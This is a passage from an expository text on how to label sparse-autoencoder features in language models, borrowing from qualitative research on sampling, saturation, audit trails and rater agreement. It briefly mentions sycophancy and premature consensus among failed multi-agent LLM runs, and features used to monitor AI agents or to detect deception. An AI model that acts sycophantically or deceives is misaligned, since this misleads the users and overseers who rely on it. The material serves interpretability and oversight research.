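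The passages at the top of a feature page are the easiest to interpret, but weaker activations are not meaningless. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed readers five short excerpts, four of which activated the same feature, and asked them to pick the one that did not. All four active excerpts came from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so the researchers could compare weak activations with strong ones. Paulo and Belrose did the human reading themselves, for 56 features of a small language model. They picked the right excerpt 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time among the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing.

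In a second version of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth. If a feature were simply on or off and had a single meaning, nobody could find the odd one out except by guessing. A language model found it 51% of the time when four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. When one came from the strongest tenth and four from the weakest, it found the odd one about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not simply on or off with a single meaning. A label based on the strongest tenth may therefore not fit excerpts from the other nine.

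A random sample of all a feature's activations gives a fairer picture of what the feature usually responds to and lets the annotator estimate how common each sense is. But most activations are usually weak, so twenty random passages may include none of the strong ones, which tend to matter most for the model's output.

Sampling across the whole range is a compromise, and the results depend on how the annotator divides the range. Bricken and colleagues used intervals of equal width, while Paulo and Belrose used tenths that each contain the same number of activations. Suppose that 80% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest of 11 equal-width intervals, and that one sense, which makes up 5% of all activations, occurs only there. An annotator who reads two passages from each interval has an 88% chance of missing that sense. With 22 random passages, the chance would be 32%. Reading equal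 numbers from each tenth is never more likely to miss a sense than reading the same total number of random passages. Equal-width intervals are still sensible for an annotator who mainly wants to know how the meaning changes as the activation gets stronger.

All of these passages activate the feature, so they can show that a label is too narrow but not that it is too broad. The label "English text" fits every English passage about the Golden Gate Bridge. To rule it out, the annotator needs passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature. The most useful are near-misses, which closely resemble the active passages. For a supposed Golden Gate Bridge feature, they might be about the Brooklyn Bridge or San Francisco's cable cars. An annotator can find near-misses by searching inactive text for words from the label, or make them by changing one detail of an active passage. Random inactive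 text is much less useful, because even a vague label will exclude most of it.

Theoretical sampling means choosing each new passage to help settle a particular question. Glaser and Strauss told researchers to seek out groups that would make the data more diverse. For example, an annotator deciding between the labels "bad news" and "courteous set phrases" could test a birthday thank-you note, which has courteous phrases but no bad news. This is usually the fastest way to choose between two labels, since annotators can write the passage they need. It works less well for finding a sense that nobody has thought of, since the annotator chooses passages with the existing candidates in mind. Passages chosen this way also can't be used to estimate how common a sense is, so an annotator who also samples at random should keep the random passages separate.

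### One neuron, several meanings

Even a random sample represents only the corpus it came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter. BERT is an early language model from Google, and its last layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one per neuron. The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in a given corpus.

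On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An annotator who read only one of these corpora would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

The researchers then tested how common this was by having two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

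They also tried random directions, arbitrary mixtures of neurons that there is no particular reason to expect the model to use. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions, so a coherent set is poor evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. In another corpus, the sentences farthest in the same direction will share a different topic. A few outliers also appeared repeatedly. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

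Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and whole-sentence representations. Bricken and colleagues found SAE features more consistent than neurons, so the problem is probably smaller for features. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some stable meanings. In almost 2% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four corpora. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. Their advice to use several datasets applies to features too, and following it takes little extra work. It matters most when researchers label a feature from web pages and then use it to monitor an AI agent's transcripts.

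### Choosing features

Researchers also choose which features to read, and that choice limits what they can say about a dictionary. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of work on neurons, found that all the methods it had reviewed up to that point were limited to the most salient neurons. With SAEs, researchers often search for a concept instead. For example, searching a dictionary's labels for "deception" may turn up a dozen clear features.

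That search can show that such features exist, but not that most features in the dictionary are clear, because features with vague labels were unlikely to appear in the results. It also cannot show that the dictionary has more features for deception than for weather, unless somebody searches just as hard for weather.

Claims about the whole dictionary need a random sample of features. If an annotator reads 100 random live features and finds 70 of them clear, the share of clear live features in the dictionary is probably between 61% and 79%, whether it contains 4,000 features or 12 million. But random sampling is a bad way to find rare features. If one feature in 100,000 concerns deception, a random sample of 100 has a 0.1% chance of including one. Researchers who want to find deception features and also describe the dictionary need both a targeted sample and a random one, and should report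 them separately.

Researchers can also choose features "at random" in two ways. They can give every feature the same chance of being chosen, or they can pick random tokens and read whichever features are active on them. With the second method, a feature active on 10% of tokens will turn up over 1,600 times as often as one active on 0.006%. Sampling by token would suit a study of what typically happens inside the model, but would give a distorted picture of what the dictionary contains.

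### What saturation means

Qualitative researchers usually justify stopping by saying that they have reached saturation. The term comes from Glaser and Strauss, but Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found that people now use it in several incompatible ways. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, add a further distinction. The main versions are:

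- **Data saturation:** new material repeats what earlier material contained. An interviewer can form this impression while listening, before coding anything.
- **Code saturation:** new material yields no new codes, and the codebook stops changing.
- **Meaning saturation:** new material adds no further nuance to the codes that already exist.
- **Theoretical saturation:** new material no longer develops the properties of a category, even after the researcher has looked for the most varied cases. This is the original version, and it depends on theoretical sampling.

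Different versions of saturation can give very different stopping points. Hennink and colleagues analysed 25 interviews from a study of HIV care. *To saturate or not to saturate?* (Braun and Clarke, 2021) reports that the first interview supplied 53% of the codes and that code saturation came after nine interviews. The researchers needed 16 to 24 interviews to fully understand some of the rarer, more abstract codes, and they never fully understood others.

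The gap can be even wider with features. An annotator who reads the top examples for the "bad news" feature, all of them apologies, will reach data saturation after three or four and code saturation soon afterwards. The annotator will still be far from theoretical saturation, having not yet looked at anything that isn't an apology.

### How many interviews are enough?

Until the 2000s, advice on sample sizes rested mostly on habit. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to measure saturation instead. They used 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, 30 from Ghana and 30 from Nigeria. The interviews covered how women discuss sex and how accurately they report it to researchers. They coded the interviews in batches of six, starting with Ghana, and recorded every new code and every change to a code's definition.

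The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes. The researchers had found 80 of them (73%) after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five codes, only one of which was new in substance. Code definitions settled more slowly, with 21 of the 36 revisions made by the twelfth interview.

"How Many Interviews Are Enough?" concludes that saturation had mostly occurred by twelve interviews, but common codes appeared much sooner than rare ones. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, 34 had appeared within the first six. Of the 39 least common codes, only 62% had appeared after six interviews and 82% after twelve.

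Other researchers have often treated twelve as a general rule. Braun and Clarke cite a study of videos that checked for saturation at the eighth and twelfth video because twelve was supposedly the minimum. They have also seen the number attributed to their own book, which does not recommend it. Guest, Bunce and Johnson had good reasons to expect early saturation in their own data, because they asked similar women the same questions in the same order on a fairly narrow subject.

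The number doesn't obviously apply to feature annotation. The first six interviews produced about 13 new codes each, whereas a short excerpt might produce two or three. Top activating examples also tend to be much more alike than interviews are, so an annotator who reads only those would probably stop finding new codes quickly, whatever the feature responds to.

### A rule for stopping

There is also a flaw in how the 2006 study measured saturation. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, point out that a percentage of all the codes in a dataset must reach 100% by the last interview, however many codes further interviews would have produced. A researcher also cannot calculate it until the study is over. They propose a ratio that researchers can calculate as they go:

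new information = new codes in the latest run ÷ codes in the base set

The base set is the first few interviews, and a run is the latest two or three. In their worked example, four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new codes, which makes a base of 37. The next four produce 4, 3, 1 and 0. With runs of two that overlap by one interview, the ratios are:

- interviews 5 and 6: (4 + 3) ÷ 37 = 19%
- interviews 6 and 7: (3 + 1) ÷ 37 = 11%
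- interviews 7 and 8: (1 + 0) ÷ 37 = 3%

If the researcher has set a threshold of 5%, they stop reading here. Guest, Namey and Chen would place saturation at interview six, with two more to confirm it.

They tested the rule by drawing 10,000 random resamples from each of three real studies. In 40 interviews with a fairly uniform group of men in the United States, the typical stopping point was also six interviews, which contained 78% of the codes the whole study produced. In 60 interviews from Kenya and South Africa, it was eight or nine, which contained only 62% to 64% of the codes. A researcher who followed the rule there would typically have missed more than a third of the codes. Even a threshold of zero new codes raised the share found to only 69%. The rule makes a decision to stop easy to report and compare, but it does not show that few new codes remain to be found.

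To adapt the rule, an annotator would have to read the passages in random order, because in a list sorted by activation they could meet the stopping condition long before reaching the weaker examples. They would also need a larger base. If six passages yield eight codes, one new code is 12.5% of the base, so a 5% threshold is equivalent to a threshold of zero.

### The chance of missing a sense

*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (2018) describes a different approach, which starts from how common a theme is and asks how likely a sample is to include it. Small samples find only the most common themes. For a feature, if one sense accounts for a share p of the activating examples, then n random draws will miss it completely with probability

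(1 − p)ⁿ

If a sense makes up 5% of the examples, a random sample of 20 has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 examples. A single odd passage is easy to dismiss as noise, so annotators may need to see the sense twice, which requires 93 examples for the same 95% chance.

| Share of activating examples | Chance that 20 random draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it twice |
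|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 473 |

None of this applies to the top 20 examples, because they are not a random sample. If a sense never activates the feature strongly, an annotator can read even the top 200 examples without seeing it.

Guest, Namey and Chen reject this kind of calculation for most interview studies because it assumes a random sample, while researchers usually recruit people for a purpose, and because it requires knowing in advance how common a theme is (p). Both objections are weaker for features. Software can draw activations at random, and the annotator can set p to the rarest sense they want to catch, for instance accepting the risk of missing senses rarer than 5%. The draws still have to be independent. Twenty activations from one long document may be little more informative than a single example,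 so it is safer to take one from each document.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The table says how likely a sample is to miss a sense of a given size, but an annotator who has finished reading may want to know how much is probably still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, answers this from the sample itself. If n₁ is the number of senses that have appeared exactly once in n random draws, then

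share of activations that belong to unseen senses ≈ n₁ ÷ n

Suppose an annotator sorts 60 random passages into six senses, with 31, 17, 9, 1, 1 and 1 passages in them. Three senses have appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next random passage has a new sense is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. The estimate uses senses seen once because a sample that contains several of them has probably missed others that are about as rare.

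The estimate gives the total share of the unseen senses but not their number, so that 5% could be one sense or fifty very rare ones. It is also rough in small samples. If no sense has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. It also depends on an honest count of the senses seen only once, because an annotator who discards them all as noise will always get zero.

The estimate also shows why a short run without new codes is weak evidence. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018) describes a rule from Francis and colleagues: analyse perhaps ten interviews, then stop after three in a row add nothing new. Three passages contain much less material than three interviews. If unseen senses still made up 20% of a feature's activations, three random passages in a row would contain nothing new about half the time.

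### A saturation curve from failed AI agents

The largest saturation curve from AI data comes from agent transcripts, and nobody has published a comparable one for features. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models discuss questions and coding tasks over several rounds. They took 3,211 runs that ended in a wrong answer and sorted the failures into six broad categories and 26 fine labels, mostly with the help of other language models. "Premature consensus", for example, means the agents agreed too early without checking the answer.

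They then drew random samples of different sizes, ten of each, and counted how many of the labels each sample contained:

| Runs in the sample | Broad categories found | Fine labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |

As in the interview studies, common labels appear almost at once and rare ones take far longer. But the curve measures how quickly a sample recovers a finished taxonomy, which is easier than discovering one. Pitre and colleagues built the 26 labels from all 3,211 runs. Someone who had read only 50 would have had to invent labels from those, and might have divided the failures differently. The broad categories are an even weaker test, because the researchers chose all six before they began. Saunders and colleagues call this a priori thematic saturation, meaning that the data contain examples of categories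 the researcher already had.

The end of the curve also depends on very few runs. The label "sycophancy" applies to only one of the 3,211 runs, and a random sample of 2,000 has a 62% chance of including it. Whether a sample of that size finds all 26 labels therefore depends almost entirely on whether it includes that run.

The finished list also can't show how many failure types are still unseen. When the researchers merged proposed labels, they instructed the language model not to keep "tiny one-off labels". Dropping one-offs makes a taxonomy easier to use, but the Good–Turing estimate depends on them. As a better check, annotators who had not seen the taxonomy described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 of the runs, and 93.4% of the errors they identified matched one of the fine labels. The other 6.6% give a rough idea of what the labels leave out.

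### Do meanings wait in the data?

Braun and Clarke object to the idea of measuring saturation. They developed reflexive thematic analysis, which treats themes as interpretations that researchers produce rather than discover in the data. They think most saturation studies assume that codes already exist in the data, stay fixed during the analysis and have interchangeable examples, since counting how many codes are left to find requires this. A researcher who returns to the same interviews with a new question can find something new, so there is no natural end point. When to stop is a judgement that depends on the study, and researchers can't make it entirely in advance.

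They also suspect that saturation is often used rhetorically. Journals include it in their checklists, and some researchers who doubt the concept claim it anyway because reviewers insist. Saunders and colleagues found similar unease in published work, where several teams declared saturation and then did more interviews to make sure. The underlying problem is that a claim of saturation is a prediction about data nobody has collected, and the only way to test it is to collect more.

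One alternative is information power, which Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed in 2016. They argue that a study needs fewer participants when each one provides more relevant information, and they list five things to consider: how narrow the aim is, how closely the participants match it, how much established theory the study can use, how good the interviews are, and whether the analysis examines a few cases in depth or compares many.

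Most of this also applies to features. An annotator may need only a few well-chosen passages to learn whether a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in French as well as English, but needs many more to describe everything the feature responds to. Editing a passage and rerunning the model is roughly like conducting a good interview, because the annotator learns more from each example. But information power doesn't specify how many examples to read, and two annotators could weigh the five considerations differently and neither could show that the other had stopped too soon.

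Braun and Clarke's objection applies only partly to features, because the same passages activate a feature no matter who reads them. An annotator can miss some of these passages, and the probability of missing them does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

Annotators may still divide that set into senses differently. One person may count rejections, delays and refusals as three senses, while another treats them all as bad news. The second annotator will run out of new codes sooner and get a lower Good–Turing estimate from the same passages. In that respect Braun and Clarke are right, and a claim that a feature is "saturated" means little without the list of senses the annotator used.

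An annotator can avoid part of the problem by counting how often the label fails instead of counting senses. After settling on a label, the annotator draws 59 new activating passages at random and checks whether the label fits each one. If it fits all 59, then with 95% confidence it fits at least 95% of the feature's activations in that corpus. The annotator must still judge what counts as fitting. A label as broad as "English text" could also pass easily, so the annotator needs near-misses as well.

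## Memos and audit trails

An annotator who changes a label from "apologies" to "polite delivery of bad news" may not remember the reason a month later. If only the final label is kept, nobody else can find out how many labels came before it or which passages they failed to fit. Qualitative researchers keep two kinds of record to prevent this. A memo is a dated note in which the analyst works through an idea, a doubt or a reason for changing a code. An audit trail is the full set of records, including memos, that an outsider can use to trace how the analyst got from raw data to conclusions.

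### What memos are for

Glaser told researchers to put memos ahead of other tasks because ideas they don't write down may be lost. Charmaz values memos mainly because they get people writing early and keep them productive. In *Memoing in qualitative research*, Birks, Chapman and Francis (2008) report both views and give examples from their study of nurses taking degrees in Malaysian Borneo.

The team sorted its memos into three types. Operational memos record decisions about method. In one, the team explains that it moved from interviews to focus groups because it already had plenty of interview material and thought the nurses might feel more comfortable in a group. In coding memos, the team asks what is going on in a set of passages. One of these sums up a code with an unfinished sentence that a nurse might say, "After completing the degree, I now understand that nursing is…". Analytical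 memos are for developing theory. In one, the researcher wonders why the degree seemed to change the nurses more at work than at home, and considers whether a professional identity is less ingrained than a personal one.

Some memos are about the analyst. The principal researcher wrote that she kept asking whether her memos reflected what she really thought or whether she was trying to convince herself that everything fitted. She decided it was a bit of both. The team first kept a separate journal for such reflections, but dropped it as the memos became more candid.

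Methodologists disagree about whether to sort memos by type. Strauss and Corbin divide them into operational, coding and theoretical memos, Charmaz distinguishes only early and advanced ones, and Glaser sees no advantage in dividing them. Birks and colleagues found that their own types increasingly overlapped. A title, a date and cross-references are probably more useful to an annotator than a type, because they help someone find the memo that explains a particular label.

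Glaser also warned against writing memos inside the data, where a reader could confuse the participant's words with the researcher's ideas. Something similar can happen on a feature page. If an annotator types a guess into the label field, the next person may take it for a finding. The guess belongs in a separate memo, such as this one for the invented "bad news" feature:

> **Apologies or bad news?** AK, 4 March. See log entries 1 and 2.
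>
> I settled on "apologies" after about ten passages and skimmed the other ten. That was too soon, because all twenty came from customer-service email. The two rejection letters and the declined invitation contain no apology. Bad news would explain them, but so would the thanks and compliments they open with. I was hoping to find a feature for refusals, and "bad news" is close to that, so I need to give "thanks and compliments" a fair test. Next I'll write thank-you notes with no bad news in them.

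### What an auditor checks

The audit trail became popular through the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, whose *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) proposed four criteria for judging qualitative research. UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching page from the University of Connecticut, pairs each criterion with its quantitative counterpart:

- **Credibility** (internal validity) is whether the findings ring true, and in particular whether they match how the participants themselves see things. A feature has no view of its own, so an annotator has to check the label against what the feature responds to and what it does.
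- **Transferability** (external validity) is whether the findings apply elsewhere. Lincoln and Guba leave that judgement to whoever wants to apply them, but the researcher must describe the original setting in enough detail. For a feature, the setting includes the corpus, since the same neuron can seem to mean different things in different corpora.
- **Dependability** (reliability) is whether a repeat of the study with similar people in a similar setting would produce the same findings.
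- **Confirmability** (objectivity) is whether the findings come from the data and not from the researcher's biases.

An audit can cover dependability and confirmability together. The auditor judges dependability by reading the notes on how the study proceeded, and confirmability by comparing the findings with the data. *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails* (Cutcliffe and McKenna, 2004) describes the confirmability check in more detail. The auditor traces findings back to the data, considers whether the inferences are logical and the category names appropriate, and estimates how much the researcher's bias affected the result. Lincoln and Guba saw some advantage in waiting until the study was almost finished to bring in the auditor, so that the auditor would not become part of the team.

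For the records themselves, Lincoln and Guba used six categories from a 1983 dissertation by Halpern, who drew on the auditing of financial accounts. The categories carry over to features fairly easily:

| Halpern's category | In an interview study | For a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, field notes, documents | Model, layer and dictionary version; corpus and random seed; passages in the order read |
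| Reduced and analysed data | Condensed notes, working hypotheses, hunches | Codes for each passage; every label tried, with date and author |
| Reconstructed and synthesised data | Themes, conclusions, final report | Final label; any group the feature belongs to; published claims |
| Process notes | Notes on method and trustworthiness | Reasons for rejecting labels; passages that don't fit; features examined but not reported |
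| Intentions and dispositions | Research proposal, personal notes, expectations | What the annotator hoped to find; the search that led to the feature |
| Instrument development | Pilot studies, draft interview schedules | SAE training settings; versions of the feature page or of the coding instructions |

The dictionary version matters because feature 20,417 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 20,417 in another. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random selection, so anyone who uses the same seed and software on the same corpus will get the same passages. The order of reading matters because someone who starts with twenty apologies will read a rejection letter differently from someone who starts with the letter.

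### Three log entries

The log for the "bad news" feature could begin with the facts that stay the same, such as the model, layer, dictionary version, feature number and corpus. The first three entries might then be:

| Entry | What AK did | Labels | Misfits and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AK, 3 March | Searched existing labels for "refusal" and opened nine features. Chose this one because its page was the clearest. Read the top 20 passages, strongest first. | Proposed "apologies". | No misfits. Left eight features unreported: four had mixed meanings, three were near-duplicates and one responded only to the word "no". |
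| 2. AK, 4 March | Read 22 more passages, two from each of 11 activation intervals, in random order (seed 7). | Rejected "apologies". Proposed "polite delivery of bad news" and "courteous set phrases". | Two rejection letters and a declined invitation contain no apology. |
| 3. AK, 5 March | Wrote ten thank-you notes without bad news and five curt notices with it. Recorded what each label predicted, then ran the model. | Rejected "courteous set phrases", because no thank-you note activated the feature. Kept "polite delivery of bad news" for now. | "Flight cancelled. Go to desk 4." activated the feature but isn't polite. |

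A published paper would probably contain only the last label and a few good examples. A reader of the log also learns that AK was looking for refusals, that the feature was the clearest of nine, and that the word "polite" is in doubt.

### Unreported selection and late revisions

The eight unreported features affect how much evidence the ninth provides. Olah and Jermyn argue that some observations, such as Hooke's of cells, are so striking that selection hardly matters. Most feature pages are much less striking. In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in most sets of top examples even for random directions, so one clear page out of nine is weak evidence of anything unusual.

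Revising a label after seeing the test result, then testing it again, makes it more likely that a wrong label will pass by luck. Suppose a wrong label has a 5% chance of passing some test by luck. If an annotator tries ten wrong labels on the same test, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The revisions are legitimate, since constant comparison consists largely of revising, but a reader who sees only the label that passed will think the test was much harder than it was. If the log records all ten labels, the reader can ask for a new test on new passages.

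Preregistration deals with the same two problems more strictly. Before seeing the results, researchers file a dated plan, usually in a public registry, stating their hypothesis, data and method of analysis. Readers can then compare the finished study with the plan. Any change counts as a departure from the plan, whereas researchers who keep a log can change their plan as they go and record each change.

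Because a label comes from reading passages, an annotator can't preregister it at the start, but can explore first, keep a log, and then preregister a check of the label. For the "bad news" feature, the plan could specify the exact label, a fresh random sample of 59 passages, the rules for deciding whether a passage fits, and the number of failures that would lead the annotator to reject the label. Researchers can also preregister how they select features, for example by promising to report on all 100 features in a random sample.

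AK's third entry is an informal version of this. AK wrote the predictions down before running the model, but kept them in a private log, so outsiders can't verify the order. A public registry wouldn't fully solve this problem. In a clinical trial, the results don't yet exist when the researchers file their plan, but an annotator can run the model in seconds, look at the answer and then "predict" it. A partial remedy is to take the random seed from a number that nobody knows yet, such as next week's lottery draw, so that the annotator can't choose a convenient sample before filing the plan.

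### Objections to audit trails

Cutcliffe and McKenna think that audit trails put too much emphasis on method. In their account, expert researchers rely on intuition built up over years and often can't explain how they reached an insight. An auditor who demands a visible chain of steps would be judging experts by rules that mainly help beginners. They add that two people can reason logically from the same evidence to different conclusions. In the care of suicidal patients, for example, some argue that nurses need better training in close observation, while others argue that observation is the wrong kind of care. So an auditor who disagrees with the researcher has not shown that the researcher reasoned badly.

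They also argue that shallow findings are the easiest to trace. An auditor can find repeated phrases from participants in the transcripts, but an interpretation that goes beyond the participants' words is harder to verify. This objection applies well to feature labels. The label "apologies" is easy to trace to the word "sorry" in the top passages, but "bad news" is the better label, even though that phrase never appears in the rejection letters. An auditor who favored short, obvious links would therefore choose the worse label.

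The argument from expertise is weaker. Cutcliffe and McKenna decline to say how much experience makes someone an expert, and nobody has annotated SAE features for long enough to have a well-tested reputation for accuracy. Cutcliffe and McKenna cite Einstein, whose theory came well before the technology to test it, and suggest judging findings by how well they work, or by their "fit and grab". Their suggestion is a good reason to test a label, but a record of how many labels the annotator tried is still needed. "Grab" is also a poor guide here, since "apologies" was the label that first appealed to AK.

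In a commentary on Cutcliffe and McKenna, the nursing researcher Tina Koch argues that they define an audit too narrowly. She thinks readers are the ultimate auditors. In her approach, researchers keep a journal of their decisions and reactions and work it into the published text, so that readers can see how an interpretation arose even if they would have interpreted the data differently. She gives novices rules but admits she is often tempted to analyse data intuitively herself.

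In *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research*, Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002) doubt that an audit trail makes research rigorous. A trail can prove that someone made a decision without showing whether it was a good one, and an audit at the end comes too late to correct mistakes. They want researchers to check their work as they go, by looking for negative cases and letting each round of analysis determine what data to collect next.

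Memos answer part of this criticism, though a clear, honest memo can still record a bad reason for a decision. Birks, Chapman and Francis (2025), in a follow-up also called *Memoing in qualitative research*, argue that memos are more complete than a simple audit trail because they record the thinking behind a decision as well as the decision. Memos can also change the work while it is under way, as when AK's memo led to the thank-you notes.

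An annotator can also invent an audit trail after settling on a label, by writing a tidy account of how the evidence led there, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Software that saves a dated copy of each entry makes this harder, although it can't show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

Few outsiders are likely to check an audit trail, because an auditor has to work through somebody else's notes for little credit. *The Research Audit Trail* reports that more than 600 studies have cited Carcary's 2009 proposal for a two-part trail, with a "physical" part that records the stages and decisions of a study and an "intellectual" part that records how the researcher's thinking changed. Those citations suggest that researchers like the idea, but they don't show that anyone audited the studies. If reviewers only ask whether a trail exists, researchers have more reason to make it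 long than to make it useful.

At five extra minutes per feature, logs for 100 features would take about a working day, but logs for every live feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take five centuries. It makes more sense to keep full logs only for features that support a published claim or a safety monitor.

### Repeating the reading

Cutcliffe and McKenna doubt that an auditor who arrives late and never met the participants could reproduce the original researcher's findings. With a neural network, the auditor can have nearly everything the annotator had. Given the model, dictionary, corpus and seed, the auditor can draw the same passages, write a label without looking at the log, and then compare it with the logged label. A different seed gives a fresh sample, which tests the label as well as the record. The auditor can also rerun AK's thank-you notes or write better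 ones.

Rerunning an analysis makes some kinds of fabrication easier to detect. If AK claims to have read 22 passages drawn with seed 7, the auditor can check that seed 7 produces those passages. But the auditor can't reproduce AK's reasoning, or discover that AK opened thirty features and recorded only nine. Rerunning also requires access to the model and its dictionary. Outsiders can download many open models and dictionaries, but they can't load Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAE to check Anthropic's reading of a feature.

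Public tools already store much of the technical part of the record. Neuronpedia identifies each feature by its model and dictionary. Users of Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library name the model and the repository that holds its transcoders, and set thresholds for how much of the attribution graph to keep. They specify each intervention by layer, position in the text, feature number and new value, so a second person can repeat it exactly. An auditor would still need to know which version of the repository was used, because its owner can change the files.

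These tools record much less about the annotator. The *circuit-tracer* paper describes places to record labels and groups, but none for the reasons behind them, the labels a user rejected, or the passages that didn't fit. A visitor to a Neuronpedia page also can't tell how many people read the examples, found no pattern and left without writing anything.

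## Whether different annotators agree

If a second person reads the same passages as AK and writes a different label, at least one of the labels may need work. Researchers can look for such conflicts by having two people label the same features independently and measuring how often they agree. People who label data for machine learning often do this, but interpretability researchers have done it only occasionally, even though many of their claims depend on someone's judgement that a feature makes sense.

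### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose annotators A and B each judge whether 100 features are interpretable:

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: not interpretable | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 features, which sounds good. But both of them say yes to most features, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the passages. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.88 × 0.87 of the features and both would say no to 0.12 × 0.13, which adds up to 78.12%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

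κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 features, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6.

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If A and B had the same 15 disagreements but both said yes to 43 features and both said no to 42, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case. People checked chatbot replies for human-like behaviour, and they agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot had explicitly mentioned a relationship with the user, but their chance-corrected score was 0.101.

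Some researchers treat such low scores as an artefact. *MARCH* (2025) concluded that the low kappa for one question about the quality of long answers did not reflect real disagreement, because nearly all the raters gave the same answer. That isn't always a safe conclusion. A and B rejected 20 features between them but agreed on only 5. Either annotator's answers would do for a rough estimate of how many features are interpretable, since 88% and 87% are almost the same, but anyone who wants to discard the uninterpretable ones would get two very different lists. It is therefore worth publishing the whole table along with kappa.

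Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even with some ratings missing. *CWF* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between items and how much from the raters.

### One reader per feature

In early studies of SAE features, one person usually read each feature. For example, Jermyn's blind scores in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) can't show whether anyone else would have given similar scores.

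Two studies used more raters but divided the features among them. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 features from one language model and seven people rated 192 from another. They judged whether each feature was interpretable, answering yes, maybe or no. Each rater took one feature from every SAE, except for one person who took two, and the totals imply that each feature had only one rater. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used the same design with five raters and 81 SAEs. It collected 405 ratings, apparently each of a different feature.

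This is a sensible way to compare types of SAE, because a strict rater is equally strict with all of them. It also covers more features for the same effort. But it can't show whether two people would agree about any one feature. The gated SAE paper tested whether some raters gave higher scores than others, found weak evidence that they did, and acknowledged that the ratings had a "significant subjective component".

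For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random live features from each SAE together. Discussing the features may well have caught mistakes, but it left no separate judgements to compare. The researchers expected errors in both directions, since they could have been overconfident about features with several meanings and missed abstract ones.

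The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) were machine-learning researchers from an online chat group for people interested in AI safety. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave random SAE features an average of 52.8 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. They also wrote a description of each feature and neuron. The paper reports that the raters often described the topic of the passages, such as politics, and mistakenly overlooked the grammar, such as plural nouns.

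Two annotators who both make this mistake will agree on a wrong label. Agreement therefore can't establish that a label is correct, particularly when the annotators have similar training and see the same page. The researchers suspected that a more varied group would have disagreed more. They also suggested trying different instructions. One easy change would be a form that asks about topic and grammar separately.

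### Spotting the intruder

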